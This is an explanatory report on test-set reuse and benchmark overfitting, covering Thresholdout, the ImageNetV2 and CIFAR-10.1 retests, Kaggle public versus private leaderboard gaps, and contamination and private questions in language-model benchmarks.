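The threshold is also slightly random, so the analyst can't find the exact holdout average by testing where the reply changes.

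The protection comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. It adds enough noise that replacing any one record barely changes the probability of any reply. The majority vote relies on exact scores, each of which reveals a little about every answer, and the noise hides that information. Dwork and colleagues proved that a model built from such replies will score about as well on new data as on the holdout set. The threshold makes the budget last longer, because a reply that only confirms the training average reveals very little.

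They tested this on artificial data with 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 attributes, none of which had any connection to the yes/no label. The analyst chose 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the holdout set, then combined them into one classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout set was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the measured accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

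The method makes the replies less precise, and in the experiment they could be off by as much as 4 points. An analyst who overfits too often uses up the budget and then needs new data. With the theorem's constants, the formal guarantee also requires a holdout set of about 70 million records for 1,000 requests, an error of at most 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues say that these settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with far less data, but without the theorem's guarantee.

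### Why leaderboards rarely use these methods

No major leaderboard for language models appears to use the Ladder or Thresholdout. One obstacle is that the tests are too small. For 1,000 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, Zheng's formula would guarantee only that the error is at most 41 points, which is too loose to rank systems less than a point apart. Zheng also asks why a host with a million labeled examples to spare wouldn't give them to the participants as training data.

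Both methods work only if the host controls all access to the answers. Many AI benchmarks are public, so developers can score their own models as often as they like without submitting anything. Even on a hidden test, the host has to know who is submitting for the Ladder to work. In Zheng's analysis, the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts a participant holds, and someone who opens a new account for each submission gets as much information as on an ordinary leaderboard. Thresholdout needs a second score for comparison. A model trained on general text has no obvious training score for a particular benchmark, although results on a separate set of practice questions could be used instead.

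The Ladder would also make a leaderboard less informative, because it would show a developer's new model only if that model clearly beat the developer's previous best. A buyer may want to know the score of a cheap model that set no record. Competition hosts therefore tend to rely on simpler measures. They limit daily submissions, ban duplicate accounts and keep part of the test for the final ranking. Keeping part of the test back gives a reliable final result, but the public scores can still become inflated during the contest.

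Test sets may also need less protection than the worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt point out that developers who use a test only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule on their own. This could explain why heavily used tests sometimes show little overfitting.

Allouah and Duchi (2026) argue in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this explanation is weaker for modern leaderboards, which often publish a separate score for each task. Suppose three models arrive in turn, scoring 90% and 10% on two tasks, then 60% and 60%, then 10% and 90%. By average score, only the second model improves on the first. But the third is the best choice for someone who cares mainly about the second task, so its result is also informative. With many tasks, far more submissions can be the best at something, and developers can react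 to each of them. For a fixed accuracy, the number of questions needed in the worst case grows like log k when the number of tasks is small and fixed. If users can weight the tasks as they wish, it grows like √k once the number of tasks reaches the order of log k.

Allouah and Duchi tested this with an attack on saved results from four language model benchmarks. They took two models, created thousands of random rules for deciding which model answers each question, and combined the successful rules by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's task scores if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The final system ranked first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% with task scores, but it never ranked first on held-out questions.

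The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and it was designed only to exploit the test. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

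## Retesting image classifiers on new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images

Ordinary researchers don't set out to exploit a test, as someone using the majority-vote attack does. But by 2019 they had been tuning image classifiers, models that name the object in a picture, against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost ten years. To check how well the resulting scores held up on new images, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on it. Every score fell, and researchers have argued about why ever since.

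CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny color pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and 10,000 of the pictures form the test set. The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its organizers never released the labels of the official test set, so most papers report scores on a separate set of 50,000 validation images, which developers also use for tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore made a new version of the validation set. On both benchmarks, a model's score is the percentage of images for which its first choice matches the label.

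### Building CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

The creators of CIFAR-10 took their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images sorted by search keyword. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, came from the same collection:

1. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and listed the 25 most common keywords in each class. The most common one for airplanes was "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test.
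2. One of them picked about 9,000 new candidates under those keywords, following the instructions once given to the student labelers. A second removed any that were unclear.
3. They drew 2,000 images at random in the original keyword proportions and removed near-copies of pictures already in CIFAR-10.

ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images and took more work:

1. They downloaded 208,145 candidates from the photo site Flickr, dating from the two years after the original collection ended.
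2. They showed the candidates to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in grids of 48, and asked them to tick every image that contained an object of a given class. At least ten workers saw each image. The fraction who ticked it is the image's selection frequency.
3. They mixed original ImageNet images into the same grids, which gave those images selection frequencies too.
4. For each class, they sorted the original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions.
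5. They looked through the whole set and replaced wrong or duplicate images, repeating this until nothing changed, which took 33 rounds.

The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the original ones, so the new set looked, if anything, slightly easier. Recht and colleagues ran no models on either new set until it was finished, so nobody could have chosen a model or an image for its effect on the new scores.

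They then tested 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and about 65 on ImageNetV2. The models ranged from methods that predate modern neural networks to the best systems of 2018, and nearly all ran on code their developers had published.

### Every score fell, but the order barely changed

The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Old score | New score | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
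|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 34 | 34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
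| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

A model's old score predicts its new one well. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to each benchmark:

CIFAR-10: new score ≈ 1.69 × old score − 72.7

ImageNet: new score ≈ 1.11 × old score − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. A slope above 1 means that a one-point lead on the old images became a lead of more than one point on the new ones.

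Splitting a score drop into adaptivity gap, distribution gap and sampling error helps to narrow down the cause. Sampling error is the easiest to rule out. With 10,000 new images, it should stay within about one point 95% of the time and within two points 99.99% of the time. It can, however, explain small changes in rank, so PNASNet's fall from first to third need not reflect the winner's curse. PNASNet and the new leader both scored 72.2% to one decimal place, and the standard error of each score is about 0.45 points.

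### The winner's luck was too small to matter

The adaptivity gap includes the effect of luck in a single selection, and the formula for equally good models gives an upper limit on that effect. On 50,000 images, the standard error of a score near 83% is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 50,000), or 0.17 points. The expected maximum of 65 draws is about 2.35 standard errors above the mean, so picking the best of 65 equally good models would inflate its score by about 0.4 points, compared with PNASNet's drop of 10.7 points on the new images.

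The true figure must be lower than 0.4 points, because the models were far from equally good and all classified the same images. Even if developers had privately tried 10,000 equally good models, the best score would on average exceed their true accuracy by 3.85 standard errors, which is only about 0.65 points. For 34 models on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the inflation is at most about half a point, whereas the winner's accuracy dropped by 2.9 points on the new images.

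The CIFAR-10 winner lost the least accuracy of all 34 models, and PNASNet, the ImageNet winner, lost less than the ImageNet average of 11.8 points. This pattern also doesn't fit luck in a single selection, which should make the winner fall further than the other models.

The two retests therefore provide little evidence about the winner's curse in its narrow sense, because both old test sets were too large for it to show. The effect can still matter on smaller tests. With 500 questions instead of 50,000, picking the top scorer among 65 equally good models would inflate its score by about 4 points.

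### Why a slope above 1 counts against adaptive overfitting

Adaptive overfitting could have raised scores by more than the luck of one selection, and mostly for the newest models. Suppose a new model leads an old one by four points, and half of that lead comes from fitting the original test images. On equally difficult new images, the lead would shrink to two points, and the fitted line would have a slope of 0.5. If all recent progress had come from overfitting, the line would be flat at its upper end.

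Models that led on the old images tended to lead by more on the new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had already found this in a first round of tests on 30 models, reported in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, where the slope of new accuracy against old was 1.62. The best network in that round beat a standard ResNet by about 4 points on the old images and 8 on the new ones. Cutout, a training method that blanks out part of each picture, raised one network's score by only 0.1 points on the old images but by about 1.5 points on the new ones, although with 2,000 new images the 1.5 could easily be off by a point.

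A slope above 1 is less surprising than it sounds, though, because a harder test spreads out scores that were close to 100%. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(skill − difficulty)

If the difficulties follow a bell curve and every image becomes harder by the same amount, then Φ⁻¹(score) falls by the same amount for every classifier, where Φ is the normal distribution function. On CIFAR-10, a fall of 0.45 would turn scores of 98.4%, 93.5% and 88.5% into 95.5%, 85.6% and 77.3%. The measured new scores were 95.5%, 85.2% and 77.5%. A uniformly harder test would therefore produce almost exactly the line that Recht and colleagues found, even with no overfitting.

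A harder test produces a slope well above 1, so the later CIFAR-10 models had to match that steeper slope to show no overfitting, and they did. The match is slightly worse on ImageNet, where Φ⁻¹(score) fell by 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet. If PNASNet had fallen by only 0.31, it would have scored 73.7% instead of 72.2%. That 1.5-point difference could come from overfitting, sampling error, or new images that vary more in difficulty. Recht and colleagues stress that the model behind these calculations is only an illustration, so it can't settle the question.

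The slope of the line cannot reveal overfitting that inflates every model's old score by the same amount. If reuse of the test had added three points to all the old scores, the line would be lower but just as steep. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their argument, but another of their experiments bears on it. They divided the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts, then repeatedly trained a model on four parts plus the old test images and tested it on the remaining part. If years of tuning had fitted the models specifically to the old test images, scores on these other images should have been lower. A VGG network, a standard design, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts, compared with 93.6% on the old test set and 84.9% on the new one. Two stronger CIFAR-10 models and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

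This is good evidence against a large uniform inflation, since the left-out images came from the original collection and nobody had used them for testing. However, the images were not completely fresh, because developers had also tuned their models to learn well from them.

### Slightly harder images can produce the whole drop

The distribution gap is the most likely explanation, since sampling error has been ruled out and there is little sign of overfitting. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates to measure how much the choice of images affected the scores.

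| Rule for choosing the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten images per class with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three test sets by hand, yet the average score varied by 14 points between sets. Scores on the original test set varied by about as much across nearly all the neural networks developed after AlexNet. A small change in how people filter the images can therefore affect scores about as much as years of progress in the models.

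The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. By that measure, the new set at 0.85 should have been much easier, but models did worse on it than on the original.

On CIFAR-10 there were no selection frequencies to vary, and the cause of the drop is less clear. Recht and colleagues tested several possibilities:

- About 8% of the old test images are near-copies of training images, which makes them easy. For a model that scored 93%, removing them lowers the score by only 0.6 points.
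- Retuning a VGG network's settings for the new images raised its score from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- Adding half of the new images to the training data raised the score on the other half by at most half a point.
- A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.
- Nine graduate students labeled the images that models found hardest in each set. Their average accuracy was about the same on both.

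Given these results, small differences in human filtering are the most likely explanation, but the results do not show what those differences are. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) likewise attributes the shift in CIFAR-10.1 to the people who filtered the images. It also describes CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuild from Tiny Images with different annotators.

### Regression to the mean made ImageNetV2 harder

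In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the ImageNet drop to a bias related to the winner's curse, but one that affected the choice of images rather than models.

Each image has a true selection frequency, the fraction of all possible workers who would select it. Recht and colleagues could only estimate this frequency from about ten workers per image. For a true frequency of 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. The noise is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, so matching images by their estimated frequencies seems fair.

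Matching images by their number of ticks tended to pair a worse Flickr image with a better ImageNet one. Most of the Flickr candidates were poor, and many had nothing to do with their class. When one of them got eight ticks out of ten, there was a good chance that it was a mediocre image that happened to be shown to lenient workers. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality check years before, so an image with eight ticks was more likely to be as good as its score indicated.

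Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and, to match the piles, keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, which is about one in a thousand. The fair coins that remain have the same record as the rigged ones, but if someone flips them ten more times, they will average five heads.

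The same problem hid the bias in ImageNetV2. Its average selection frequency of 0.73 came from the same votes used to choose the images, so it was too high for the same reason a benchmark winner's score is. This could also explain the puzzle of the set at 0.85, whose images needed high measured frequencies to be included.

More workers would have reduced the bias but not removed it. In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues show that the matched set is a mixture. Some of its images have true frequencies distributed like ImageNet's, and the rest are distributed like the unfiltered candidates:

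share that matches ImageNet = n / (n + α + β)

n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe how the candidates' true frequencies are spread. When α and β both equal 2, the share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

### Correcting the ImageNet gap

To measure the bias, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes, mixing old and new images in the same grids and having 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, compared with 71% and 73% in the first experiment. Both averages rose, probably because the new experiment accepted only workers with a good record and paid them more. But the workers couldn't tell which set an image came from, so these changes are unlikely to explain why the order reversed.

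The original votes show the bias too. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in model scores grew from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noise causes the problem. When they chose images using some workers' votes and checked them with other workers' votes, the images' average selection frequency fell from 0.71 to 0.69, while ImageNet's stayed at 0.71.

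They then estimated what the models would score on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. The starting point was an average drop of 11.7 ± 1.0 points, and they corrected it in three ways:

1. They gave more weight to the new images whose frequencies were underrepresented, using the 40 new votes per image. The drop shrank to 5.7 points. Forty votes are still noisy, so some bias remained.
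2. They applied the jackknife, a method that recalculates an estimate with one worker left out at a time and uses the changes to extrapolate to an unlimited number of workers. This gave 4.6 points.
3. They fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies, with the randomness of the votes built in, and a smooth curve for how model accuracy depends on the true frequency. This gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

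By the last estimate, about 8 of the nearly 12 points came from the way the new images were matched. That estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curves, but the jackknife, which relies on different assumptions, gives a correction in the same direction. Engstrom and colleagues expect the jackknife to correct too little, because the bias seems to shrink slightly faster than the method assumes.

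The correction also changed the slope, from 1.13 ± 0.05 with their set of models to 1.01 ± 0.09. The ImageNet result is therefore no longer evidence that later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. It still doesn't suggest that they gained less, although the interval extends down to 0.92, where models 10 points apart on the old images would be 9.2 points apart on the new ones.

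The remaining 3.6 points could be adaptive overfitting, a further distribution gap or both. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate these, because nobody knows the models' true scores on images from the original distribution. They name two other biases that could explain some of the remaining gap. Some workers tick more images than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise that the correction ignores. The original images also passed two rounds of judging, several years apart, while the new ones passed only the second. If people's idea of a class changed between rounds, the new images might have failed the first.

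### Images with more than one correct label

Even after the correction, *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) called the reasons for the ImageNetV2 drop unclear, and noted that some of the new images dated from 2012 to 2014, after the original collection. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an analysis that accounted for the models' uncertainty and found a smaller drop than first reported.

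Many photographs show several objects, but ImageNet accepts only one answer, so a model that names the desk in a picture labeled "keyboard" gets no credit. In the largest reanalysis, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used newer annotations that list every valid label. They found more than one valid label in about 48% of ImageNetV2 images, compared with 16% of the original ones. With one accepted answer per image, the 315 models they tested scored 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original images. When any valid label counted as correct, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

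If those figures are right, the 78 models can have almost no adaptivity gap. But the two sets of labels came from different annotation projects, and a project that lists more labels per image gives models more chances to be right. In an earlier count of 1,000 images from each set, cited by Anzaku and colleagues, 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones had multiple valid labels. A difference that small would explain much less of the drop. The gap also persisted for many models under the more generous scoring, so multiple labels can't be the whole explanation.

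### Measuring the adaptivity gap without a new collection

All these studies estimate the adaptivity gap indirectly, as what remains after accounting for other causes. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured one part of it directly. They pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly drew new training, validation and test sets from the pool, which removes any systematic distribution gap. For each draw, they trained a network with 30 random combinations of learning rate, training length and other settings. They picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, then compared the two winners' test scores. The validation winner's test score is a fair estimate because the test images were not used to choose it. Any amount by which the test winner scores higher therefore measures the inflation.

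Across eight network designs, the average excess was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, and the ranking of the designs didn't change. In 48% of the runs the excess was zero, nearly always because both methods had picked the same configuration. The formula for equally good candidates would give an excess of about 0.4 points for the best of 30 on a test of 10,000 images. The lower result makes sense, since some configurations really were better and all of them were tested on the same images.

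Fregonara and colleagues also ran the selected CIFAR-10 configurations on the new images in CIFAR-10.1. The test winners did not beat the validation winners by more than the usual variation between runs, so their small advantage on the original test set had been luck.

The inflation was larger on small datasets. It averaged between 1.0 and 1.6 points on MRPC, which has about 4,000 examples in total and tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Even there, the only change in the ranking was a swap between two neighboring models that were too close to tell apart.

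One such search on CIFAR-10 inflates the score far too little to explain drops of 3 to 15 points. The experiment doesn't show the total inflation from many searches in which each team starts from the last team's winner, because a random search doesn't use its earlier results. Someone who adjusts the settings after each test score could overfit more.

Recht and colleagues propose a cleaner test for future benchmarks. A benchmark's creators would collect one large set of images, split it at random into two test sets, and keep one hidden for several years. A model's score on the public set minus its score on the hidden set would equal the adaptivity gap, apart from sampling error. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

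## Retesting in Kaggle contests and on new questions for language models

Recht and colleagues wanted a benchmark whose creators split one large test set at random and kept part of it hidden. Kaggle contests already work this way. Participants upload predictions for the whole test set without knowing which items count toward the public leaderboard. Kaggle scores the public and private parts separately but shows only the public score while the contest runs. The private score decides the winner. If the split is random, the distribution gap largely disappears, and the difference between the two scores measures the adaptivity gap.

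### Public and private scores in 120 contests

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They studied 34 of them most closely, because these used plain accuracy, which made it possible to calculate error bars. They looked for overfitting in three ways:

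1. They plotted private against public accuracy for every submission. If overfitting were widespread, public scores would keep rising while private scores stalled.
2. They repeated this for the top tenth of submissions by public score, which had probably adapted most to the public items.
3. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split of its errors would produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

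In 33 of the 34 contests, private scores rose with public scores, and the fitted line was close to the line where the two are equal. The gap between public and private scores, averaged over all submissions, was between −2 and +2 points in 29 contests, and about as many gaps were negative as positive. Overfitting would have made most of them positive, but chance can produce this pattern because all submissions in a contest are scored on the same split, and one part may happen to be easier.

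The other five contests had larger gaps, and all of them had small test sets.

| Contest | Public items | Private items | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | The split was not random |
| DecMeg2014, on brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | Data from only seven people, and the split was not random |
| PadhAI, on detecting text in images | 90 | 210 | Very small test |
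| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Very small test |
| Prediction Reviews Sentiment Analysis (Light) | 400 | 100 | Very small test |

Roelofs and colleagues found these causes by reading the contests' data descriptions and forums. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set, but say firm advice would need a broader study.

An average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the best ones. In two of the four contests with the most submissions, the top tenth of entries had a visible gap of about one point between public and private scores. One was a speech recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. On a yes/no test of that size, the majority-vote attack would reach about 99% with as many random guesses as there were submissions. But the real participants' private scores were slightly higher than their public ones.

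In the other, a contest run by the insurer Allstate, the public scores were too high. Some of that excess is ordinary regression to the mean, because Roelofs and colleagues picked the top tenth by public score. If all 24,532 submissions had been equally good and their noise independent, the top tenth would have scored 1.75 standard errors too high on average. With 59,657 public items and accuracies around 55%, that is about 0.4 percentage points. Luck in the split would typically add or subtract another 0.2 points, so there may have been a little adaptive overfitting, but not much.

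The third check gave the strongest hint of overfitting to the leaderboard. Gaps too large for a random split were most common in the top tenth of submissions, less common among all submissions, and least common among each team's first submission, which nobody could have tuned to the leaderboard. But the calculation assumes each submission had its own random split. Many teams probably used the same software, so one unlucky split could give many of them unusually large gaps. Also, on a test with 200,000 items, even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

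### Leaders who lost their place

Small score gaps can still change who wins. The public leaderboard shows each participant's submission with the highest public score (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). The public leader is therefore the best of many entries, each already the best of several attempts.

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a clear case of adaptive overfitting by a single team in a contest on detecting Higgs boson events, which had nearly 2,000 participants. The team was first on the public leaderboard but finished eighth, still ahead of almost everyone else. It had said that it was adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its results showed a sharp peak on the public data that was missing from the private data.

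A fall in rank is weaker evidence of an inflated public score when the private test is small. MS MARCO is a benchmark for search systems with 5,793 public queries. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that when its organizers tested the entries on 45 private queries, the public leader came about third or fourth on average, depending on the scoring rule. The standard error on the private set is about 11 times larger than on the public set, so several close competitors could easily overtake a leader whose public score was accurate.

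Roelofs and colleagues avoided using rank changes as a measure for this reason. But the private ranking is safer than the public one for comparisons with human competitors. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, awards medals by the private leaderboard because some submissions had overfit the public one.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Thousands of submissions inflated scores far less than the worst case allows. One proposed reason is that most submissions are nearly the same. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, define the similarity of two models as the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong. Similarity averaged 0.85 across all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models, compared with the 0.62 expected if the models had made their mistakes independently.

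When one model's score is accurate, a very similar model's score must be close to accurate too. The union bound ignores this and adds up every model's chance of error as if none of them overlapped. For ImageNet's 50,000 images, an exact version of the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that 257,397 models fixed in advance all score within one point of their true scores. Accounting for a similarity of 0.85 raises that number about fourfold, to roughly a million.

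Mania and colleagues raise the limit to 100 million by making a stronger assumption, that every model gets a certain group of easy images right and that the models err independently on the rest. The first part is roughly true, since on more than half of the images at least 60 of the 66 models were correct. The models also share mistakes on hard images, so the second part is false, but Mania and colleagues argue that this probably makes the real limit higher still.

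Similarity depends on accuracy, so it is easier to interpret after converting it into the correlation ρ used earlier for the inflation formula. For two equally accurate models:

ρ = 1 − (1 − similarity) / (2p(1 − p))

At the ImageNet models' average accuracy of 75.6%, a similarity of 0.85 gives a correlation of 0.59. Mania and colleagues also ran an automated search for CIFAR-10 networks, and its 20 highest-scoring designs had a similarity of 0.976. Two independent models with these designs' average accuracy of 96.9% would already agree on 94% of images, so the correlation is 0.60, almost the same as on ImageNet. In both cases, the correlation reduces the inflation from a single selection by a little over a third.

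These guarantees cover models fixed in advance, but developers who tested models on ImageNet learned from earlier results. A developer who makes d yes-or-no decisions based on test scores could end up with any of 2^d models, so a guarantee for 257,397 models covers only about 18 such decisions. A guarantee for a million models covers about 20, and one for 100 million covers about 27. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* estimates that researchers have tested models on ImageNet's 50,000 images thousands of times.

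Mania and colleagues prove a better bound for adaptive choices. If all the models that a developer might have built fall into few enough groups of near-copies, the same test can support about the square of the usual number of submissions. Whether this condition holds in practice is unknown. Their experiments measured similarity only among models that people or search programs had produced, but the condition also covers models that other test results might have led to. The paper also leaves open why image classifiers are so similar and whether the same is true for other tasks.

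### Tests with many possible answers

Having more answer options also makes a test harder to exploit, because a random guess among 1,000 labels is almost always wrong. The score from random guessing therefore hardly varies, and an attacker learns little from it about which guesses were right. The earlier proof gave a limit on the worst-case bias that is about √m times smaller with m options. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) then presented attacks that match this limit up to logarithmic terms, which settled how much overfitting is possible.

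A real attacker would start from a good model instead of random guesses, so the 2019 study of multiple classes gave its attacker the predictions of a standard ImageNet model with about 75% accuracy. Using the model's confidence in each label to guide the guesses helped only slightly, and attacking only the images on which the model was least confident helped a little more. The best method, choosing only among the model's top few labels for each image, raised the score by about 3 points after 5,000 submissions. The majority-vote attack would gain about 10 points on a yes/no test of the same size.

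The success of that method also shows a limit of the argument. When a good model has narrowed 1,000 labels to two plausible ones, the test is close to a yes/no test for anyone using that model.

Having many classes can't explain the Kaggle results either, since many of those contests had only two. Dogs vs. Cats received 1,225 submissions on 3,750 public images. The majority-vote attack could have gained about 18 points there, but the contest was not among the five with large gaps. Blum and Hardt suggested that participants don't use the leaderboard as an attacker would, which is probably the better explanation for such cases. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these reasons.

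### New arithmetic problems for language models

Kaggle participants don't have the hidden answers, but language models train on web text that can include a public benchmark's questions and answers. Neither similar mistakes nor a large number of answer options protects a test against a model that has memorized it.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) retested models on GSM1k, a set of newly written word problems that resembled those in the public benchmark GSM8K in style and difficulty. Both small and large models in several families did worse on the new problems, but the scores of the strongest models at the time dropped only slightly. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized the benchmark.

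The drop in scores depended on the model family, as we would expect from contamination. If selection luck were the cause, the top scorers should have dropped most, and a harder test should have lowered nearly every model's score. The evidence is not conclusive, because a developer can also tune a whole family of models to one style of problem without using the test questions. Current models solve nearly all problems of this kind, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

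### Private questions in the Artificial Analysis index

Some evaluators now keep their questions private from the start. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September that version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, would include more private test sets "to prevent gaming". Version 5 followed in October. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, says that private questions or hidden answers account for 60% of the weight in the new version. It also says that the overall leader's margin over the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. The report concludes that the new index removed points that models had gained by optimizing for public questions.

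The weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* make that conclusion doubtful. If five of the nine tests count as private, their weights add up to the reported 60%. The same method gives 40% for version 4.2, which matches the figure in the newsletter The Code's copy of the company's version 4.3 announcement.

| Test | Weight in v4.3 | Weight in v5 | Private questions or answers |
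|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to software projects) | none | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | 15%, new version | Yes |
| CritPt (physics) | 10% | 10%, new version | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | none | 15% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 10% | No |
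| Humanity's Last Exam, replaced by HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 10% | 5% | No |
| GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR | 25% | none | No |
| **Total weight of private tests** | **45%** | **60%** | |

Only 15% of the weight moved from public to private tests, all of it to FrontierCode 2.0. Tests or test versions that were new in version 5 received 65% of the total weight.

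The scores that IT之家 gives also suggest that contamination is not the main cause. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 46 on the index, 12 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. On HLE-Diamond, which has public questions and a 10% weight in the index, Kimi got 37% and Claude 68%, which accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. Terminal-Bench-Science, also public, can account for up to 4 more. Kimi scored 34% on it, and the top model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, Kimi scored 25.5% and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%, about the same as Google's closed model Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

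The open-weight models may simply be weaker at the skills the new tests measure. Contamination could still have raised some of their scores on the old tests, but comparing two different mixes of tests can't show whether it did. The comparison also can't show whether the top-ranked models lost more than others, because no model took both a public and a private version of the same test.

AutomationBench could provide a cleaner comparison. Artificial Analysis runs 657 held-out tasks from this benchmark, which the software company Zapier also publishes. If the held-out tasks are a random sample of the benchmark, running the same models on both parts with identical settings and scoring would show differences caused by selection, tuning and contamination, as on Kaggle, rather than by a change of subject.

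### Telling luck from contamination

If the top models on a public test drop more than the others on private questions, that alone doesn't show whether luck or contamination is the cause. Picking the top scorer favors both lucky models and contaminated ones, which have memorized answers, so either cause can make the leader fall furthest.

Someone who has the results for each question can separate them, starting with the random split that Xu and colleagues used:

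1. Pick the winner on one half of the public questions and score it again on the other half. The average drop over many random splits estimates selection luck.
2. Subtract the winner's score on the private questions from its score on the second half. This difference contains contamination, adaptive overfitting and any distribution gap.
3. Measure the drop from public to private questions for models that finished training before the public test appeared. They can't have trained on it, so their drop estimates the distribution gap.

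The last step is only approximate because older models tend to be weaker, and a harder test can lower weak models' scores by more or less than it lowers strong models' scores.

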